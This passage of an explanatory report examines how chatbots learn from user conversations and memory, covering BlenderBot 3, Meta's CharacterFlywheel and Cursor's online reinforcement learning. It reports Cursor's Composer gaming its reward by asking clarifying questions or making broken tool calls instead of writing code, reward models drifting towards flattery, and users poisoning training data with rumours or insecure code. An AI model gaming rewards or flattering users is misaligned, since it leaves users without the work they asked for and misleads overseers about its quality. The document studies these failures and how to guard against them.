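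An expiry date limits this problem. If a share q of entries of some type becomes false each month, the chance that one is still true after t months is

(1 − q)^t

If 5% of users change their medication each month, for example, a stored entry about a user's medication has a 74% chance of being right after six months and 54% after a year. The chatbot could ask the user again after six months. It should keep an entry about an allergy much longer, since forgetting it could be dangerous.

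When a user corrects an entry, the program should stop retrieving the old version. Xiang and colleagues found that a small model using Mem0 chose the right preference 53% of the time when it retrieved only the updated entry, but 26% of the time when it retrieved the old one too. In Park's test, described earlier, old facts also kept coming back unless the program retracted them in the stored record.

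Removing a false belief from a chatbot's memory requires deleting more than the visible entry. Some chatbots also search past conversations, so they may find the belief there or save it to memory again. If the company has trained a model on the conversation, deleting the entry doesn't change the model's weights.

### Before users share a memory

Sharing memory entries between users would let a chatbot use what one person taught it in conversations with everyone else, but it would also spread mistakes, as happened with SimSimi. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models whose only source was a shared memory. When the memory contained one false entry and nothing to contradict it, the models repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99% of tests. When it also contained a true entry, they gave only the false answer in 15% of tests and both answers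 in another 29%. With three or more false entries and one true one, they gave only the false answer in 42% of tests.

The safest rule is to keep memory entries private unless someone decides to share them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that saving something to shared memory must never silently widen the group of people it applies to. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) separates reusable experience, such as how to complete a task, from personal preferences, and calls for consent before real users share anything.

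A developer could add human review before entries are shared, because only a few would be worth sharing. A reviewer would remove personal details, check factual claims against outside sources, and reject generalisations about groups. The program should also link each shared entry to the original, so that a correction or deletion reaches every copy.

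## Have chatbots improved by learning from filtered conversations?

Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far only in experiments. The fullest accounts of the use of these methods on public chatbots come from Meta, which retrained BlenderBot 3 on its users' conversations and later did the same on a much larger scale with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. People liked the retrained chatbots better, but Meta has published much less about whether they also became more truthful or less prejudiced.

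### What the public said to BlenderBot 3

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months in 2022. All came from US adults who had agreed to share them. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. About 30% of users tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages, and 26% of conversations were adversarial.

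Three paid annotators judged each message in a sample of about 13,000. They rated 66.3% of users' messages good, compared with 83.1% of the chatbot's. In adversarial conversations, the figures fell to 45.5% for users and 77.2% for the chatbot. Annotators found 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, so a chatbot that learned to imitate all 2.5 million user messages would have learned from roughly 250,000 inappropriate ones.

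The amount of abuse depended partly on publicity. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with users recruited through advertisements, who were much less hostile. After the launch and the news coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. A filter that works well in a small trial may therefore have to handle much more abuse soon after a public launch.

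Users liked 2.3% of the chatbot's replies, disliked 2.2% and left the rest unrated. Annotators judged 89.7% of the liked replies good, but also 82.5% of the unrated ones, so the odds that a reply was good were less than twice as high if a user had liked it. Complaints were more informative. When a user called a reply nonsensical, the odds that it was good were about a quarter of those for an unrated reply, though annotators still judged 53% of these replies good.

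### Users' ratings and annotators' labels

Users had rated so few replies that Meta needed a reward model to score the rest. Xu and colleagues trained several reward models on different data and tested them using messages on which all three annotators had agreed. They also tested how well each model distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones.

| Training data | Correct on good and bad messages | Correct on safe and unsafe messages |
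|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' ratings, minus unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Annotators' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Annotators' labels and cleaned ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Annotators' labels, users' ratings and public safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

One method in the SafetyMix experiments, removing users who often disagreed with the model's predictions, gained only 1.3 percentage points. Replacing users' ratings with annotators' labels gained far more, even though there were fewer labels (about 23,000) than ratings (about 94,000). The comparison is somewhat unfair to users, because annotators also decided which answers counted as correct in the test.

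Once the researchers had annotators' labels, users' ratings added very little and even made the model slightly worse at recognising unsafe messages. Xu and colleagues used the version in the last row for most of their training, accepting a small loss of accuracy on ordinary quality for a large gain in safety.

### How much selection helped

The researchers then used a small version of BlenderBot 3, with 3 billion weights, to compare ways of training on the conversations. For each one, the reward model scored the new replies, and a program calculated how many words those replies shared with ideal replies written by members of the research lab.

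| Data added to training | Reward model's score | Word overlap with ideal replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the chatbot's replies | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies that users had rated, good and bad | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Only replies the reward model approved | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Approved replies, plus rejected ones to avoid | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, in two rounds | 94.5% | 17.8 |

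Training on everything users wrote made the chatbot worse. Training only on the chatbot's approved replies, instead of all its replies, raised the score from 84.2% to 90.3%. This comparison is the fairest test of selection because both versions used the same training method.

But the reward model that chose the replies also did the scoring, so a chatbot trained on those replies should score well even if the reward model's scores are wrong. Selection made no difference to word overlap, which doesn't depend on the reward model. Overlap is a crude measure, because two good replies can have few words in common, so it might have missed a real improvement. Overlap did rise when the chatbot also learned from rejected replies.

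### Learning from bad replies

To teach the chatbot what to avoid, Xu and colleagues used the Cringe loss, a method that four of them had helped to introduce in 2022. For each word of a bad reply, the program picks another word that the model considers likely at that point. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log [ P(other word) ÷ (P(other word) + P(bad word)) ]

If the bad word has a probability of 0.6 and the other word 0.2, the loss is 1.39. If training brings both to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.69. The developer doesn't need a better reply to the same message, so the method is easy to use on millions of old conversations. However, the other word comes from the model's own guesses and may not lead to a sensible reply.

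This drawback became obvious when the researchers tried to make the small model safer. Training it to avoid its unsafe replies often made it incoherent, probably because it had too few examples of what to say about sensitive topics. Teaching it to change the subject worked much better. The table shows how often its replies were safe in ordinary conversations and in the most hostile ones.

| Version of the small model | Reward model's score | Safe, ordinary conversations | Safe, most hostile conversations |
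|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on approved and rejected replies | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Also trained to avoid unsafe replies | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Given one stock reply instead | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Given varied stock replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Also taught when not to use them | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

With a single stock reply, the model learned to change the subject constantly, and its general score fell sharply. The varied replies mentioned the topic the user had raised. To stop the model from overusing them, the researchers also showed it harmless conversations in which a stock reply was the wrong answer. This restored its general score without making the model less safe.

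Choosing training data by a general measure of quality can make a chatbot less safe. In the second row of the table, training on replies that the reward model rated well raised the general score by seven points but made the model slightly less safe in hostile conversations. The researchers suspect that safety was only one of many qualities the reward model had learned to judge, and that some of the replies it rated well were unsafe.

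The near-perfect safety figures also warrant some caution, because the classifier that judged the replies had found the unsafe examples for training. As with Optimus, stock replies could also teach the chatbot to avoid talking about minorities, especially if trolls often insult a group and the stock reply names that group. Teaching the chatbot when not to change the subject should help, but Xu and colleagues' main tests don't compare how it treated ordinary questions about different groups.

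Meta also retrained the safety classifier that screens the chatbot's replies. On the public's conversations, its F1 for unsafe messages rose from 51 to 98. The old classifier's low score was to be expected, because it had already screened those conversations and the unsafe replies left in them were the ones it had missed. Retraining adapted the classifier to the public's conversations but made it worse at catching messages that paid workers had written to fool such classifiers, where F1 fell from 86 to 79.

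### The full-size BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of training on the full model, which has 175 billion weights. They accepted a reply as a good or bad example only if the classifiers' confidence was above 80%. They also threw out good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. After the first round, they found that the reward model missed some poor replies, so they added simple rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation.

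Annotators then judged new replies in 213 conversations. They rated 85.3% of the original model's replies good. That share rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. These ratings are much better evidence than the reward model's score because they came from people. But all 213 conversations were harmless up to the point where the chatbot replied, so the improvement doesn't show how the full model handled trolls.

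Ordinary users seemed to agree with the annotators. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new model's replies and 2.12% of the old one's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40% and 1.63%, respectively. These figures come from 957 conversations. If half of those were with each model, and they were as long as earlier conversations, users clicked thumbs-down about 80 times for the new model and 95 times for the old. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, though the difference in thumbs-up probably isn't.

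Nobody trained a full-size version on the unfiltered conversations, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of filtering from the benefit of more data. Results from the small model suggest that filtering mattered, at least as measured by the reward model. Annotators could mark faults such as off-topic, nonsensical and repetitive replies, but they had no separate category for false ones, so their labels are little guide to whether a reply was true. A fluent reply that named Sydney as Australia's capital might well have counted as good.

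### How CharacterFlywheel learns

Two years after launching BlenderBot 3, Meta had a far larger source of conversations. Its AI Studio lets people create characters and share them for others to chat with. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how the company improved the model behind these characters over 15 versions, starting from its own Llama 3.1. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, the last in April 2025. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

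1. The current model talks to the public and to internal testers, and Meta collects the conversations.
2. Software filters them for safety and privacy, then selects a varied sample.
3. Annotators compare pairs of replies and say which is more engaging. They also flag faults and rewrite some poor replies.
4. Engineers train reward models on the annotators' choices.
5. For each selected conversation, a model writes several new replies. The best one goes into the training data if the reward model scores it above a threshold.
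6. The chatbot learns from these replies, then goes through preference training and further training on rewards.
7. Meta tests the result, first on stored conversations and then in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each version.

Users supply most of the situations in this system, but the chatbot doesn't learn to repeat what they wrote. If the conversation about Australia's capital got through the filter, the chatbot would write several new replies to the user who insisted on Sydney, and the reward model would pick one. A new reply could correct the error, but the reward model has learned which replies people find engaging, so it could still pick one that agrees with the user.

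The filter in the second step removes conversations that fail Meta's safety checks. Rules and models also screen for personal identifiers, which should keep them from annotators and out of the training data. The software then removes messages that are close in meaning to others. This would help against a group of trolls sending the same rumour in slightly different words, but it would also discard many independent reports of the same true event, which can be good evidence, as explained earlier.

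No character can supply more than 3% of the selected conversations. Meta introduced this limit to keep the training balanced, so that one popular character's fans don't have too much influence. The limit would also restrict a group that taught one character to be abusive, but not a group that spread its messages over many characters. Nie and colleagues don't describe a similar limit for individual users.

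A content filter can also miss habits that the model picks up from a conversation's style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. They concluded that it was imitating earlier messages in the conversations it was answering. Meta now cleans up those messages as well as the replies. The researchers looked only at features such as emojis and lists, so it's unclear whether a habit such as flattery would spread in the same way.

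### Why annotators outranked users

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five reactions from users: carrying on the conversation within ten minutes, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" reaction and a written comment. They ended up using only the first two, and only to help choose replies in the fifth step. Annotators' preferences provided the main reward. The researchers give four reasons why the predicted reactions were unsafe to use as rewards directly:

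- Users rarely clicked thumbs-up on a clarifying question, even a useful one, and waited for the final answer. The prediction models therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. Rewarding this would teach flattery, and Nie and colleagues compare it to the GPT-4o update.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions varied with the activity. It was different for romantic role-play and for making images, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
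- The prediction models paid too much attention to how happy the user already was, and not enough to the latest reply.

These biases are systematic, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove them. Annotators who see a single reply and compare it with an alternative avoid most of these problems. But Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, so their preferences don't correct for a tendency to favor enjoyable answers over true ones.

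Annotators also disagreed a lot about what was engaging. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on single annotators' choices, trained models scored hardly any better than an untrained one, with about 59 to 60% correct for one type of model. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised the figure from 67% to 71%. Whether the training labels were unanimous made little difference, though the researchers warn that this may not hold for tasks that need factual precision.

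Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2% in the October batch. A new version trained on the October data predicted 72.1% of the choices in that batch. A company that filters conversations with a reward model therefore has to keep paying for new labels, or the filter will soon be little better than chance.

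### Engagement rose, but accuracy is unknown

Meta measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods during the test in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on both. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, while version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

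Some of the gain had nothing to do with learning from conversations. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%, and a later version, which let them offer pictures unasked and included other changes, added 2.1%. Better evidence for live learning comes from a test of two models with the same starting point, one trained on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and the other on conversations with older versions. The first had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Recent conversations clearly helped, but the test didn't measure how much of the benefit depended on filtering them.

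No filter on users' messages would have caught the problem with version 12. A reward model trained on the public's conversations rated its replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, the highest score yet. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. But in the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, rated version 12's replies higher only 43.7% of the time.

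Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies that the first reward model couldn't score accurately. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. Since then, Meta has treated a score above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better, but three versions are too few to show that 65% is the right limit.

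Meta could catch this mistake because the A/B test independently measured engagement, which the reward model was supposed to predict. Meta had no similar check for truth. If a reward model favoured charming falsehoods, people might well use the chatbot more, and the fault would look like an improvement in the A/B test. In the study of advice on personal conflicts described earlier, people said they were more likely to return to an AI that took their side.

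In their section on safety, Nie and colleagues describe procedures but give no results. Classifiers check characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The system rejects a new character if it fails any required rule, and sends unclear cases to people. A new version has to pass automatic tests and a review by testers who try to make it misbehave. Nie and colleagues don't report there how often the classifiers missed something, or whether unsafe replies became rarer from one version to the next.

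The researchers measured accuracy only on general exams, and only before the launch. Version 7 scored 79.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.6% for the Llama model it came from. On a difficult maths test it scored 50.5%, compared with Llama's 68.0%. Training for conversation had apparently weakened some of its abilities. These scores don't measure the effect of learning from the public, because version 7 was the last version before the public began using the chatbot, and Nie and colleagues report no exam scores for the eight versions that followed.

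Their main production measures don't include bias against groups or sycophancy either. The chatbot did become more cooperative and positive by these measures, preached less, and refused fewer reasonable requests from the public, with false refusals falling from over 20% to under 5%. Most users would welcome these changes, but a chatbot that had learned to agree too readily would also seem more cooperative and less preachy, so these measures need a sycophancy test alongside them.

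Truth matters less in Meta's product than in a general assistant, because a pirate character who describes a sea monster isn't misleading anyone. But a user may still ask the character a factual question during the adventure, such as whether antibiotics help with a cold, and a wrong answer could mislead them.

### Models that learn within hours

CharacterFlywheel's releases were weeks or months apart, but the fastest public systems now update several times a day. The two best-described ones write code and come from Cursor, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has since bought, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

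Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change as a programmer types, and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

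so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if people worked as before, they accepted about as many suggestions as they used to and had to reject far fewer.

Cursor described a similar system behind its coding assistant, Composer, in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In an A/B test, users kept the assistant's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer annoyed follow-ups. The gains were small, but Cursor can repeat the process many times a week.

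Composer also learned other ways to avoid bad scores, including the broken tool calls described earlier and asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the assistant made, so it could avoid a penalty on a risky task by asking the user to clarify the request and writing no code. The formula for Tab shows why this works, since an edit with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.05, while doing nothing earns 0. Staying silent is the right choice for a tool that offers unrequested suggestions, but not for an assistant that someone has asked to do a job.

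Cursor's engineers noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often the assistant edited code, and they changed the reward. Without that change, Jackson and colleagues write, the editing rate would have fallen sharply. Meta had the opposite problem. Its users seldom gave clarifying questions a thumbs-up, so the predicted ratings discouraged such questions. Whether a system asks too many questions or too few can depend on how it scores the absence of a reaction.

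Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to spot in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. Their argument is convincing for the two faults they describe, which both left users without the code they asked for. It is weaker for faults that users don't notice. An edit with a security hole may stay in a program for years, and the reward would count it as a success.

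*AIGQ* (2026) describes another company's system that learns quickly from users' behaviour. It suggests searches to shoppers on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day test, updating the system daily from users' clicks consistently raised the click-through rate. A search suggestion only has to attract shoppers, and clicks measure that. A chatbot that learned from clicks would need a separate test of whether its answers were true.

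Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but its engineers don't describe any filter for malicious users or bad content. They may have one they haven't written about, or they may feel less need for one, since people who use a coding tool for work have little reason to sabotage it. But a few users could still accept insecure code on purpose, and in the poisoning experiments described earlier, insecure programming habits were easier to plant than false facts. With a new version every five hours, such a habit could reach other programmers before anyone had read the code Composer learned it from.
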